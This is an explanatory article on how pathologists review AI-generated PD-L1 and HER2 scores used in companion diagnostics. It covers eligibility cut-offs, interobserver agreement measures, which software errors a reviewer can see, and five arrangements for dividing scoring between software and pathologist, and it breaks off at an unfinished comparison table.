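# Pathologist review of AI scoring in companion diagnostics: how it is arranged, tested and documented

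## Companion diagnostics, slide scores and why pathologists disagree

A companion diagnostic is a test whose result determines whether a patient may receive a particular drug. In cancer care, a pathologist (a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue) often examines a stained slice of tumor on a slide and gives it a score, which is the test result. Software can now compute that score from a scan of the slide. The value of a pathologist's check on the software depends partly on how the score works and on how well pathologists score slides without help.

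The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical tests in the United States, defines the category a little more broadly. FDA's *Companion Diagnostics* includes any device that provides information essential to using a drug safely and effectively. The definition therefore also covers tests that identify patients at high risk of serious side effects and tests that monitor response so that doctors can adjust treatment.

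A drug's label, the official document that lists its approved uses, links the drug to a test. US labels commonly limit a use to patients who qualify "as determined by an FDA-authorized test". But some approved uses don't have an authorized test yet. One example, according to FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for the cancer drug Enhertu, revised in May 2026, is its use in certain patients with any solid tumor that has the top score for a protein named HER2.

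### From biopsy to treatment decision

To diagnose metastatic non-small cell lung cancer, the most common kind of lung cancer, a doctor may remove a thin strand of tumor with a needle. The laboratory fixes the tissue in formalin, embeds it in wax and cuts slices a few thousandths of a millimeter thick. A pathologist makes the diagnosis from a slice stained with general-purpose dyes. To guide the choice of drug, a technician uses immunohistochemistry (IHC), treating another slice with an antibody that sticks to one protein. A chemical reaction then leaves a brown deposit wherever the antibody has bound.

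The next step, optional in many laboratories, is to scan the glass slide. This produces a whole-slide image, a high-resolution scan of the complete slide, which the pathologist reads on a screen and which software can analyze. R&D World cites a 2024 survey by the College of American Pathologists in which 28% of practice leaders reported that their practice digitizes slides, up from 20% in 2022. Laboratories without a scanner can't use AI scoring until they buy one, and their pathologists read slides through a microscope.

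The pathologist then gives a score, the laboratory reports it, and the oncologist compares it with the label. A mistake at any earlier step carries through to that comparison. *What practicing pathologists and oncologists should know* (Montezuma, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), a perspective from two European professional societies, lists tissue folds, air bubbles and out-of-focus regions among the faults that can spoil a software reading. It also notes that antibodies and staining machines differ between laboratories.

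### PD-L1 and the tumor proportion score

PD-L1 is a protein on the surface of some tumor cells. It binds to a receptor on immune cells, PD-1, and so damps down their attack. The drugs pembrolizumab (Keytruda) and cemiplimab (Libtayo) block PD-1. In lung cancer, pathologists summarize the stain as the tumor proportion score (TPS):

TPS = 100 × (viable tumor cells with membrane staining) ÷ (all viable tumor cells)

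A cell counts as positive if any part of its membrane has stained, even faintly. The calculation excludes dead tumor cells and immune cells, many of which also carry PD-L1. The standard rule requires at least 100 viable tumor cells on the slide. For several other cancers, labels use the combined positive score, which adds stained immune cells to the numerator, so a score on one scale can't be interpreted on the other.

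A cut-off is the score at which a patient becomes eligible for a drug. The two that matter in lung cancer are 1% and 50%, and their effect depends on the drug and the country. The UK label for pembrolizumab, *KEYTRUDA 25 mg/mL concentrate for solution for infusion* (on emc, an online library of British drug labels; label last updated August 2026), allows the drug alone as a first treatment for metastatic disease only at a TPS of 50% or more. After chemotherapy, a TPS of 1% is enough. When the drug is combined with chemotherapy as a first treatment, the label doesn't require any particular PD-L1 score. The European Medicines Agency's *Summary of opinion (post authorisation)* (2025) lists the same cut-offs for the European Union.

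The US cut-off for the same drug is much lower. Merck's *FDA Grants Breakthrough Therapy Designation for Calderasib*, a company announcement that reprints the current US indications, lists pembrolizumab alone as a first treatment at PD-L1 expression of 1% or more. For cemiplimab, the two countries differ on the combination with chemotherapy. FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Libtayo, revised in August 2026, sets a 50% cut-off for the drug alone and none for the combination, while the UK authorization reproduced in NICE's *Information about cemiplimab* requires at least 1% for the combination. A laboratory that reports only "PD-L1 positive" therefore omits the percentage the oncologist needs to apply these cut-offs.

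Suppose two pathologists read the lung patient's slide separately and score it at 48% and 52%, and the tumor has none of the mutations that would point to a different drug. In Britain, she can have pembrolizumab alone at 52%, but at 48% she can have it only with chemotherapy. The four points therefore decide whether she has the option of avoiding chemotherapy and its side effects, though an oncologist might prefer the combination even at 52%. In the United States, both readings clear the 1% threshold for pembrolizumab alone, so the disagreement matters only if the oncologist wants to use cemiplimab alone.

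The cut-offs come from the entry rules of clinical trials, and no biological change occurs at 50%. They trace back to trials such as KEYNOTE-024, which enrolled patients with scores of 50% and above, and KEYNOTE-042, which enrolled from 1%. Merck's *KEYTRUDA (pembrolizumab) Demonstrates Long-Term Survival Benefit in Certain Patients* (2025) announces long-term survival gains from both. These group results give no reason to think that a patient at 48% differs much from one at 52%.

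### HER2 in breast cancer

HER2 is a growth-signal receptor that some breast tumors carry in large numbers. The HER2 score is a grade based on how strongly the membrane stains, whether the stain surrounds the cell completely, and whether more than 10% of tumor cells show the pattern. A score of 2+ is equivocal, so the laboratory follows it with in situ hybridization (ISH), which counts copies of the HER2 gene. The UK label for Enhertu, as reproduced on emc, sets the threshold for a positive result at an ISH ratio of 2.0.

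Enhertu (trastuzumab deruxtecan) is an antibody that carries a chemotherapy drug to cells with HER2 on their surface. The table lists each grade and its consequence under the May 2026 US label, for metastatic breast cancer only.

| IHC score | Typical staining of tumor cell membranes | Category | Access to Enhertu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no staining | None | HER2 0 | None on the basis of HER2 |
| 0 with staining | Faint and partial, in 10% of cells or fewer | Ultralow | Only hormone receptor-positive disease, after at least one endocrine therapy |
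| 1+ | Faint and partial, in more than 10% | Low | As for ultralow; also after chemotherapy, whatever the hormone receptor status |
| 2+ | Weak to moderate and complete, in more than 10% | Low if ISH-negative, positive if ISH-positive | According to the ISH result |
| 3+ | Strong and complete, in more than 10% | Positive | First treatment with pertuzumab, or alone after earlier HER2-directed therapy |

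The ultralow row is the newest, with its US approval announced by Daiichi Sankyo (2025) on January 27, 2025. Until then, pathologists scoring a slide "0" had no treatment reason to distinguish a blank slide from one with a few faintly stained cells. In a testing brochure, Daiichi Sankyo now tells clinicians to look for any membrane staining in more than 0% and up to 10% of cancer cells.

The boundary that matters depends on the patient. If a woman has hormone receptor-positive disease that has progressed on endocrine therapy, ultralow and 1+ scores qualify her for the same drug, so her eligibility depends on whether there is any staining. If she has hormone receptor-negative disease and has had chemotherapy, an ultralow score does not qualify her, and the faint staining must exceed 10%.

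### How far apart pathologists are

Cooper, Russell and colleagues (2017), in *Intra- and Interobserver Reproducibility Assessment of PD-L1 Biomarker in Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer*, gave ten pathologists two sets of 60 lung cancer samples, one for the 1% cut-off and one for the 50% cut-off. Pairs of pathologists agreed on which side of the cut-off a sample fell 84.2% of the time at 1% and 81.9% of the time at 50%. The 50% cut-off decides single-drug treatment in Britain, so in nearly one comparison in five, two pathologists disagreed about whether the patient was eligible for it.

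The pathologists were also inconsistent with themselves, repeating their own call on a second reading of the same samples in 89.7% of cases at the 1% cutoff and 91.3% at the 50% cutoff. An hour of training between the two readings made little or no difference, which suggests that ignorance of the scoring rule is not the main cause.

Pathologists agree least on HER2 scores at the low end of the scale. In *Examination of Low ERBB2 Protein Expression in Breast Cancer Tissue* (2022; ERBB2 is another name for HER2), Fernandez, Liu and colleagues had 18 pathologists read 170 breast biopsies. They found 26% concordance between 0 and 1+, against 58% between 2+ and 3+. These figures are not directly comparable with Cooper's figures for pairs, since agreement is less likely when more people have to agree, but the contrast within the study is useful. Pathologists learned HER2 scoring to find strongly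 positive tumors, and for two decades it hardly mattered whether a tumor scored 0 or 1+.

That study predates the ultralow category, which depends on a still finer distinction between no staining and almost none. Montezuma and colleagues cite work in which software found HER2-ultralow cases that pathologists had missed (23.6% of cases). Calling these cases "missed" assumes the software was right. When a pathologist and a program disagree about faint staining, someone has to establish separately which of them made the error.

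### Why a percentage is hard to judge by eye

Pathologists seldom count cells, because a slide can hold many thousands of tumor cells. They scan the slide, estimate the staining in each area and combine the estimates into one number. If 90% of the cells stain in one half of the tumor and 10% in the other, the correct score is 50% only if both halves contain the same number of cells. Equal areas can contain different numbers of cells, because densely packed cells take up less room on the slide than their number would suggest.

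Pathologists have as much trouble with the denominator as with the numerator. They have to leave out immune cells that sit among the tumor cells and may stain just as brown. They also disagree about faint staining, where one sees a membrane and another sees background. Finally, a pathologist who rounds to the nearest ten will report 48% as 50%, which makes the patient eligible.

Even careful counting would leave substantial sampling error. Suppose the true TPS is 52% and a pathologist counts 200 randomly chosen tumor cells without error. About one such count in four will fall below 50% by chance. At the lower cut-off, a tumor with a true score of 2% will show no positive cells in about 13% of 100-cell samples. Real staining is patchy, which raises both figures. A program that classifies every tumor cell on the slide avoids this sampling error, but it can still misclassify cells, and a needle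 biopsy is still a small sample of the tumor.

### Measures of agreement

Interobserver agreement is how often different pathologists give the same slide the same score, or how close their scores are. Suppose pathologists A and B each read 100 slides at the 50% cut-off.

| | B: 50% or more | B: below 50% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 50% or more | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| A: below 50% | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

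Percent agreement is the share of slides on which they match, here (25 + 60) ÷ 100, or 85%.

Positive and negative percent agreement are measured against a comparator, which can be one reader or a panel. If A is the comparator, positive percent agreement is the share of A's positives that B also called positive (25 ÷ 30, or 83%), and negative percent agreement is the share of A's negatives that B also called negative (60 ÷ 70, or 86%). If B is the comparator, the same table gives 71% and 92%, so the figures mean little unless the study names its comparator. When the comparator is a reference standard, the score that a study treats as correct, the two figures correspond to sensitivity and specificity. That standard is often only the consensus of several pathologists, with the weaknesses described above.

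Kappa corrects for agreement by luck. A calls 30% of slides positive and B calls 35%, so if both were guessing at those rates they would match on 0.30 × 0.35 + 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.56 of slides. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was achievable beyond chance:

κ = (0.85 − 0.56) ÷ (1 − 0.56) = 0.66

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The pathologists in Cooper and colleagues' study reached 0.68 at the 1% cut-off and 0.58 at 50%. Kappa also depends on the mix of positive and negative cases. If the two pathologists in the table had agreed on 5 positives and 80 negatives, with the same 15 disagreements, percent agreement would still be 85%, but kappa would drop to 0.32. Comparing kappas from two studies is therefore risky unless the share of positive cases was similar.

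Weighted kappa suits grades such as HER2 scores because it penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. A disagreement between 0 and 3+ is penalized three times as heavily as one between 0 and 1+ with linear weights, and nine times as heavily with quadratic weights. Neither set of weights accounts for how a disagreement affects treatment. Two readers can have a high weighted kappa even if they often differ by one step, and for Enhertu one step at the bottom of the scale can determine whether the patient gets the drug.

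The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) works on the percentages themselves, before anyone applies a cut-off. It is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from real differences between slides:

ICC = slide variance ÷ (slide variance + reader variance + residual variance)

Say that true scores vary across slides with a standard deviation of 30 points, that readers differ in their general tendency to score high or low by 5, and that the leftover scatter is 8. The ICC is 900 ÷ (900 + 25 + 64), or 0.91, which most papers would describe as excellent. Yet the gap between two readers on one slide has a standard deviation of about 13 points, ample to put a patient on both sides of 50%. (Some versions of the ICC leave out the reader term, so that a colleague who always scores ten points high does no damage to the result.)

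All of these measure consistency, and consistent readers can all be wrong. This matters more with software, because a locked model, one whose parameters are fixed, always gives the same image the same score, so its scores are perfectly consistent even when they are wrong. Studies of whether AI help brings pathologists' scores closer together have the same limit, since closer agreement doesn't show that the scores are correct.

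### Companion diagnostics and drug-trial tools

Software that scores slides can have quite different legal standing even when the output looks the same. Many PD-L1 and HER2 programs are aids, which Montezuma and colleagues describe as adjuncts to the pathologist's own evaluation. Some have no clinical status. A PD-L1 scoring program from the Korean company Lunit, sold through the scanner maker Leica, is for research use only, according to R&D World. In a third group, the software is part of the companion diagnostic itself, as in the planned test for the lung cancer marker TROP2, which produces a score that no human reader can work out by eye.

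A regulator can qualify a scoring method as a tool for drug development. The qualification includes a context of use, which states exactly what the tool may be used for, by whom and how. Companies may then rely on the tool within those limits, for example to decide which patients enter a trial or to judge whether their tissue improved. One such tool is AIM-NASH, which scores liver biopsies in trials of drugs for a severe form of fatty liver disease. It is not a companion diagnostic, and its qualification does not allow a doctor to prescribe or refuse a drug based on its score.

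Scoring errors also have different consequences in the two settings. In a trial, random errors blur the difference between the treated and untreated groups, and the sponsor can partly compensate by enrolling more patients. When a single patient's slide is scored 48%, an error in that score can't be averaged out over a larger group. Evidence from liver trials about how pathologists behave when they review an AI score may well carry over to companion diagnostics, but an error rate that is tolerable for a trial endpoint could be far too high for a test that decides one person's treatment.

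## Which scoring errors a pathologist can see

Software scores a scanned slide by finding the tumor, separating tumor cells from other cells, identifying which cells are stained, and calculating the result. Errors can occur at any of these steps, or earlier, when the laboratory prepares, stains and scans the tissue. The reviewing pathologist has the slide image, the score and usually an overlay, a colored layer that marks what the software detected. On a PD-L1 slide, the overlay might put a red dot on each stained tumor cell and a blue dot on each unstained one.

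An error counts as visible if a reviewer with the image and the overlay could point to where the software went wrong. Reviewers may still fail to correct it. The overlay's accuracy must also be validated separately, as pathologists have done for AIM-NASH, a liver-biopsy tool for drug trials, not a companion diagnostic.

### Tissue and stain

A pathologist can see at low magnification that a slide holds the wrong tissue or no tumor. Software may score the slide anyway unless its developers have built in a check. In *Analytical Validation of Multimodal AI Test Predicting Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk*, such a check reliably stopped blank and low-tumor specimens from producing a report. Sparse samples are also easy to spot. In *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, a test of PD-L1 software on lung cancer, the cases the software misclassified commonly had fewer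 than 250 tumor cells.

The age of the tissue is harder to judge from the screen, so a reviewer would need the laboratory's records to know how old the block is. *Accuracy of whole slide image based image analysis is adversely affected* (Shaker, Sardana and colleagues, 2022) identifies old slides and old paraffin blocks as causes of less accurate image analysis.

A failed stain is more dangerous, because the result looks like an ordinary negative. If the antibody never bound, the tumor has no brown stain, and the software finds no positive cells and reports 0%. The overlay accurately reflects the slide, so the reviewer needs the control to detect the failure. The control is a piece of tissue with a known amount of the protein, stained alongside the patient's sample. The reviewer can catch the failure if the control is on the screen, or if a colleague has already checked it under a microscope.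 PD-L1 slides sometimes offer a second clue, because macrophages (a type of immune cell) often carry the protein. If there are many macrophages and none has stained, a score of 0% is suspect.

When a stain is only slightly weaker than usual, the control still turns brown and nothing looks wrong, but the software no longer counts the faintest membranes. Patients at the low end of the HER2 scale are most at risk from this error. *HER2-Low Breast Cancer*, a 2026 review, includes staining intensity, tissue fixation and the choice of antibody among the differences between laboratories that can affect HER2 software.

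### The scan

Blur, air bubbles and pen marks are visible, and a technician who notices them can clean or rescan the slide before a pathologist opens it. Software can now do some of this checking. In August 2026, Leica Biosystems (2026) announced FDA clearance for Aperio iQC DX, which it describes as the first standalone AI-assisted quality control software cleared for clinical pathology. While the slides are still on the scanner, the program checks for air bubbles, pen marks, clipped tissue, missing tissue, out-of-focus regions and striping.

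According to the company, a study with Heidelberg University's pathology institute showed that the program detected "up to 24%" more artifacts missed by technicians and cut hands-on review time by 69%. The 24% figure is the best result, and the announcement gives neither the number of slides nor the rate of false alarms. The six faults do not include tissue folds. They also do not include weak or failed stains, so a slide can pass this check and still produce a wrong score. Leica also tells users they must review all images themselves.

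Even a sharp, clean scan can change the score, because scanners record color differently. *Automatic grading of HER2 immunohistochemical whole-slide images* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes HER2 images from three scanners. The first recorded the brown stain so darkly that strongly positive areas tended to saturate, the second suppressed the brown, and the third added background noise. According to the paper, these differences rarely trouble a pathologist, but software that measures pixel intensity may underestimate the stain or find false positives in weakly stained areas. If a scanner suppresses the brown, the software could miss the faint stain in an ultralow tumor, and the patient could lose access to Enhertu.

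The largest comparison of scanners tested a different kind of prediction, whether a tumor had a mutation in the gene EGFR. For *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025), Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues scanned routinely stained slides from 323 lung cancer specimens on six scanners. They made the prediction with five foundation models, large networks that developers adapt to particular tasks. With all five, the output for the same specimen varied with the scanner. *Deep Learning Predicts EGFR Mutation Status from Histology Images*, which appears to use the same scans, reports that yes-or-no calls from five of the six scanners agreed in 90.4% of cases. Changing only the magnification on a single scanner altered the call in 7.1% of cases. Pathologist review could not have caught these differences, because pathologists can't reliably identify an EGFR mutation from such slides.

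Some programs remain accurate on a new scanner. Jiang and colleagues trained theirs on images from two scanners and tested it on 82 slides from a third. It matched the pathologists' grade 98% of the time. However, they excluded needle biopsies and slides with marked folds or uneven staining, so the program would probably do worse in routine work. In *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*, a program that outlines tumors did almost equally well on five scanners. Outlining probably depends more on shape than on color, so it would be less sensitive to the scanner than stain measurement.

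A laboratory can also miss a scanner shift if it checks only the AUC, which measures how well a program ranks positive cases above negative ones. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers scanned the same slides on different devices. The AUC stayed largely stable, but the calibration of the scores shifted. If a new scanner lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking of patients doesn't change, but some of them end up on the other side of the cut-off.

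### Finding the tumor and classifying its cells

HER2 scoring covers only invasive tumor, which is cancer that has broken out of the milk ducts. Cancer still confined to a duct can stain strongly, and software that includes it is scoring the wrong cells. A pathologist can recognize this error on the overlay as a colored patch filling a smooth-edged duct.

Smaller errors in the outline are common. On 50 slides, Jiang and colleagues' program reached a Dice coefficient of 0.89 against the pathologists' outlines of invasive tumor. The coefficient is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so if the outlines are equally large, 11% of each lies outside the other. Pathologists reached 0.94 with each other, so part of the program's mismatch is ordinary disagreement about edges. A mismatch seldom matters much when it is spread thinly along the border, but it could change the grade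 if the same area is one strongly stained duct.

With PD-L1, stained immune cells are the most likely to cause confusion. *Association of artificial intelligence-powered and manual quantification of programmed death-ligand 1* reports that software and manual scores differed partly because the software misclassified stained immune cells as tumor cells. Such errors were relatively rare, and quality control flagged samples with many of them.

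When software counts stained immune cells as tumor cells, how easily a reviewer can see the error depends on where those cells are. In a tumor with 10,000 tumor cells, of which 4,800 have stained, the true score is 48%. If the software also counts 500 stained macrophages as tumor cells, the score becomes 5,300 ÷ 10,500, or 50.5%, which is above the 50% cut-off. A reviewer could spot 500 macrophages in one clump by the red dots on them. If they are scattered singly through the tumor, one for every twenty tumor cells, finding them takes high magnification and more time than most reviewers have.

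Re-examining a slide doesn't always show whether the software or the manual score was right. *Improving the Diagnostic Accuracy of the PD-L1 Test with Image Analysis* re-examined 126 cases in which the two scores fell on different sides of a cut-off. It judged 53 to be true discrepancies, with abundant macrophages, stray stain and hard-to-classify tumor cells among the main causes. It found the correct answer difficult to establish in the other 73, which clustered around the 1% and 50% cut-offs.

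### Measuring the stain and computing the score

The next step is to decide which tumor cells are positive. Some mistakes at this step are obvious. In *Improving the accuracy of reporting Ki-67 IHC by using an AI tool*, three pathologists reviewed software counts of Ki-67, a marker of dividing cells, and accepted 93.5% of the regions on average. Where they disagreed, it was mainly because the software had counted specks of debris as positive.

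Stain in the wrong part of the cell is less obvious, because brown in the cell's interior can look like the membrane staining that counts toward the TPS. This misleads pathologists as well as software. In *PD-L1 expression assessment in Angiosarcoma improves with artificial intelligence support*, three pathologists scored tumors from 63 patients with a rare cancer of the blood vessels. Their scores differed from the software's by more than 10 points in 33 of 189 assessments. They reviewed those 33 scores and changed 27. In 11 instances, they reported that they had overscored stain in the cell's interior. A 10-point threshold is useful for large errors of this kind, but a constant 4-point error would not trigger a review.

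Software also tends to make errors on the slides that pathologists find hardest. In the test of PD-L1 software on lung cancer, the program put 25 cases in the wrong treatment category. Pathologists had disagreed about the category in 20 of those cases (80%), compared with 27% of the cases that the program got right. A reviewer's judgment is therefore least dependable on many of the slides that the software gets wrong, and those slides often score close to a cut-off.

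Small miscounts spread over a whole slide are even harder to catch. Suppose 5,200 of 10,000 tumor cells are stained and the software misses one stained cell in 13. It would count 4,800 and report 48% instead of 52%. A reviewer who zooms in on 100 tumor cells would find about four mislabeled cells, most of them probably so faintly stained that two pathologists might disagree on them.

A pathologist can easily check the final division if the software displays its counts. If it shows 5,200 positive cells out of 10,000 but reports 60%, it may be computing the combined positive score instead of the tumor proportion score (TPS).

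### The Zurich study of tumor cell content

University Hospital Zurich tested software on a related task, estimating the share of a sample's cells that are tumor. Laboratories need this figure before they sequence tumor DNA, because sequencing can miss a mutation if too few of the cells are tumor. The software has to find and count tumor cells much as it would for a companion diagnostic score, although this figure isn't one. *Impact of Preanalytical and Analytical Factors on AI-based Tumor Cell Content Quantification* (Gachechiladze, 2025) compared three estimates on 283 samples from five cancer types: the pathologist's, the software's and a bioinformatics estimate, the kind that laboratories derive from sequencing data.

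| Estimates compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Pathologist and AI | 0.41 |
| Pathologist and bioinformatics | 0.48 |
| AI and bioinformatics | 0.61 |

The study attributes the software's discrepancies with both other estimates to densely packed cells (tumor or not), technical artifacts and necrosis (dead tissue). A pathologist can see artifacts and necrosis, and can check on the overlay whether the software has counted cells there. A pathologist can also see that an area is crowded, but not that the count is wrong. *Evaluating Cellularity Estimation Methods* gives crowding as one reason pathologists' own estimates go wrong.

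The software's estimates correlated more closely with the bioinformatics estimate than the pathologists' did, but the bioinformatics estimate also has errors, so this doesn't prove that the software was more accurate. *Tumor Cell Proportion Assessment in Advanced Non-Squamous Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, a study of 204 Japanese lung cancer samples, had a similar result. Local pathologists tended to overestimate the proportion of tumor cells, and a different program agreed with a central panel better than they did. Neither finding rules out a constant error in the Zurich software. Rank correlations depend only on the order of the samples, so adding 4 points to every AI estimate would leave all three figures in the table unchanged.

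The Zurich results are also preliminary. The hospital presented them at the November 2025 meeting of SGPath, the Swiss pathology society, and the summary with these figures is on the website of PathAI, which makes the software. In January 2026, PathAI announced that the hospital would use the program routinely and said the full paper was forthcoming (PathAI, 2026).

### A constant error of 4 points

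This example uses 1,000 hypothetical lung cancer patients with the true scores below. The software scores each slide 4 percentage points too low, or reports 0% if the true score is under 4%.

| True TPS | Patients | Eligible at the 50% cut-off | Eligible according to the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 340 | 0 | 0 |
| 1–4% | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 5–45% | 232 | 0 | 0 |
| 46–49% | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| 50–53% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
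| 54–100% | 296 | 296 | 296 |
| Total | 1,000 | 316 | 296 |

If the software read 4 points too low, all 20 patients with true scores of 50% to 53% would lose their eligibility at the 50% cut-off, and nobody would gain it. If it read 4 points too high, the 22 patients at 46% to 49% would become eligible. At the 1% cut-off, reading low would exclude the 90 patients at 1% to 4%. Reading high would be easy to notice at that cut-off, because blank slides would score 4%.

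In a validation study, this software would look excellent, with 98% overall agreement at the 50% cut-off and 100% negative percent agreement. A reviewer would also not object to a score of 49% on a slide whose true score is 53%, because two competent pathologists can easily differ by more than four percentage points.

A small, consistent offset between software and manual scores appears only when someone compares many slides. *Tumour cell density quantified by artificial intelligence is associated with differential benefit*, a 2026 study of rectal cancer, compared software and manual estimates of tumor cell density on 116 slides. The software estimates averaged about 5 points higher, but on individual slides, 95% of the differences would be expected to fall between 16 points below the manual estimate and 25 above. That scatter makes the offset undetectable on one slide, whereas the average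 over 116 slides has a standard error of only about 1 point. The average doesn't show whether the software or the manual method was off.

In *Automated PD-L1 Scoring for Non-Small Cell Lung Carcinoma Using Open-Source Software*, the program scored PD-L1 on average 10% lower than the pathologists did in cases the pathologists had scored above 5%. The program and the pathologists placed 16 cases on different sides of the 50% cut-off, which affects the treatment category, and the program's score was the lower one in all 16. It identified only 71% of the patients whose average pathologist score was 50% or more. Any one of these cases could pass for an ordinary disagreement, and the pattern is visible only when the cases are viewed together, so laboratories need to check for drift as well as review individual slides.

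| Error | Can a reviewer see it on one slide? | Who or what can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tissue, or no tumor | Yes, at low magnification | Pathologist; automated check of tumor content |
| Too few tumor cells | Yes | Pathologist; minimum cell count in the software |
| Blur, air bubbles, pen marks | Yes | Technician; image quality software; pathologist |
| Tissue folds | Yes | Technician; pathologist |
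| Failed stain | Only with the control in view | Whoever checks the control |
| Non-invasive tumor counted as invasive | Yes, on the overlay | Pathologist |
| Immune cells counted as tumor, in clumps | Yes, on the overlay | Pathologist |
| Immune cells counted as tumor, scattered | Only at high magnification | Pathologist checking sample areas cell by cell |
| Stain inside the cell counted as membrane stain | Sometimes, at high magnification | Second pathologist; re-review after a large gap between scores |
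| Wrong formula | Yes, if the software displays its counts | Anyone who repeats the division |
| Faint cells missed across the slide | Rarely | Cell-by-cell comparison on many sample areas |
| Slightly weaker stain batch | No | Measurements of control tissue over time |
| Shift from a new scanner | No | The same slides scanned on the old and new machines |
| Small constant error | No | Comparison with a reference standard over many slides |

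## Ways of dividing the scoring between software and pathologist

A pathologist can stop a visible error only if they look at the slide at the right moment and have the authority to act. Laboratories can arrange the review in at least five ways, which differ in when the pathologist sees the AI score and who decides the final score.

1. Pathologist first. The pathologist gives an independent read, which is a score made without seeing the AI score. The software then shows its score, and the pathologist may revise.
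2. Side by side. The AI score and overlay are already on the screen when the pathologist opens the slide. The pathologist reports a score after weighing both.
3. Accept or reject. The AI score is the provisional result. The pathologist accepts it, or rejects it and scores the slide by hand.
4. Independent scores. The pathologist and the software score the slide separately, and a second pathologist settles any disagreement.
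5. Input check. The pathologist checks the specimen, stain and tumor region. The software then computes the score, which is final.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Pathologist time, compared with an unaided read | Record, if the system saves each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologist first | The pathologist | Longer | Independent read, AI score, final score |
| Side by side | The pathologist | Probably shorter | AI score, final score |
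| Accept or reject | The pathologist, with the AI score as the default | Shorter, except after a rejection | AI score, decision, any manual score |
| Independent scores | The second pathologist, if the scores conflict | Longer, and some slides need a second reader | Both scores, any deciding score |
| Input check | The software, once the pathologist has passed the slide | Probably shorter | AI score, quality checks, changes to the tumor region |

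### Pathologist first

In a trial of Lunit's PD-L1 software, three pathologists graded 479 lung cancer slides as below 1%, 1–49%, or 50% and above. When a pathologist's grade differed from the software's, the pathologist reviewed the slide again with the software's help. Lunit (2022) announced that the pathologists agreed more often after this step and found more patients eligible for treatment. These results don't show that the extra patients were truly above the cut-off. The software had received its CE mark, which permits sale in Europe, a month before the announcement.

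The pathologist makes the final decision using two separately produced scores and the overlay. A large gap between the scores can reveal an error that the overlay alone would not, such as hundreds of misclassified cells scattered through the tumor. It can also reveal the pathologist's own mistakes. The laboratory can later average the differences between the saved pairs of scores over many slides to look for a constant offset.

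This arrangement requires a full unaided read plus some second looks. *Deep learning model improves tumor-infiltrating lymphocyte evaluation and therapeutic response prediction*, a study of immune cells in breast tumors rather than a companion diagnostic, required a second look when the pathologist's and software's scores differed by more than 10 points. The four pathologists had to re-examine between 23% and 51% of their slides, and they changed 60% to 94% of those scores. These changes may have corrected real mistakes, or the pathologists may have deferred to the software.

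### Side by side

With Visiopharm's *PD-L1 APP, NSCLC*, the analysis can start automatically after the scan. The pathologist then opens an already analyzed image, makes any adjustments and signs off. The pathologist can still correct any visible errors but has no independent read to compare with the AI score. Seeing that score first can therefore pull the pathologist's initial impression toward it, an effect called anchoring.

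If the record shows 55% for both the AI score and the final score, nobody can tell whether the pathologist would have reached 55% alone. Visiopharm reports that in a three-site European study, its software reduced the differences between pathologists' scores and caught outliers. The differences would probably shrink somewhat even if the software were wrong, because every pathologist starts from the same AI score.

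The main attraction of using the software is saving time. Lunit (2026) advertises that its software cuts the time needed to read a TPS by 32%. A laboratory that asks the pathologist for a full independent read first can't expect that saving.

### Accept or reject

In 2011, the FDA cleared Ventana's Virtuoso system for HER2 scoring. The pathologist selects parts of the slide, the software scores them, and the pathologist verifies the score, according to the FDA summary reprinted in Innolitics' *VIRTUOSO (TM) SYSTEM FOR IHC HER2 (4B5)* (2011). A later system also requires the pathologist to check the software's score against the glass slide under a microscope, according to the summary in Innolitics' *GENASIS HIPATH IHC FAMILY* (2015). This takes longer, but it gives the pathologist a chance to notice if the camera has recorded the stain too faintly.

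A PathAI (2025) user manual for research-use-only PD-L1 software gives a more detailed procedure. The pathologist turns the overlay off, finds the tumor unaided, and then checks whether the software has marked other tissue as tumor. If it has, the pathologist outlines those areas to exclude them, and the software recalculates. If that doesn't solve the problem, the pathologist rejects the result and scores by hand. The first analysis takes about an hour but can run before the pathologist opens the case. Recalculating takes about 10 minutes and interrupts the review.

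This procedure is good at catching gross errors in the tumor region. It is weaker at catching miscounted cells, because the pathologist looks for the tumor unaided but never has to estimate the percentage that way. An acceptance also gives little information about the pathologist's own judgment, since a pathologist who accepts 55% might have scored the slide 54% or 45%, or might have barely examined it.

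### Independent scores

No marketed PD-L1 or HER2 product appears to prescribe this arrangement. The angiosarcoma study described earlier came close, but when the gap between scores was large, the pathologists rechecked their own scores instead of having a second person decide.

A laboratory would have to define what counts as a disagreement and decide whether the second pathologist sees the two earlier scores. Seeing them saves time, but the second pathologist may then simply pick one of the two. If the software and the first pathologist disagreed about the 50% cut-off as often as pairs of pathologists did in Cooper and colleagues' study, the second pathologist would have to read nearly one slide in five.

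The arrangement catches an error by the software or the pathologist if it makes their scores differ, but not if both make the same error. After a failed stain, for example, both may report 0%, so the second pathologist never sees the slide.

### Input check

The nearest example is Roche's planned test for TROP2, rather than a PD-L1 or HER2 test. Roche's *Computational Pathology* describes the pathologist checking the tumor areas before the software produces the score. The pathologist can still reject the final result but has to give a reason, according to a Roche regulatory specialist in the Digital Pathology Podcast's *Computational Pathology Is Changing Companion Diagnostics*.

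Some ordinary scoring aids include a similar step. With Roche's *uPath PD-L1 (SP263) image analysis, NSCLC*, the pathologist outlines the viable tumor and the software counts cells inside the outline. This software is an adjunct, so the pathologist can still disagree with the score.

In a strict input check, the pathologist can catch a failed stain, a blurred scan or a clump of immune cells marked as tumor, but can't correct the result if the software misses faintly stained membranes. The pathologist makes every decision before the score appears, so the score can't anchor those decisions. Anchoring becomes possible if the laboratory lets the pathologist redraw the region after seeing the score.

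### The same slide under all five arrangements

Suppose the AI score is 55%, the pathologist's independent read would be 45%, and the cut-off is 50%.

| Arrangement | Score reported | Is the patient eligible? |
|---|---|---|
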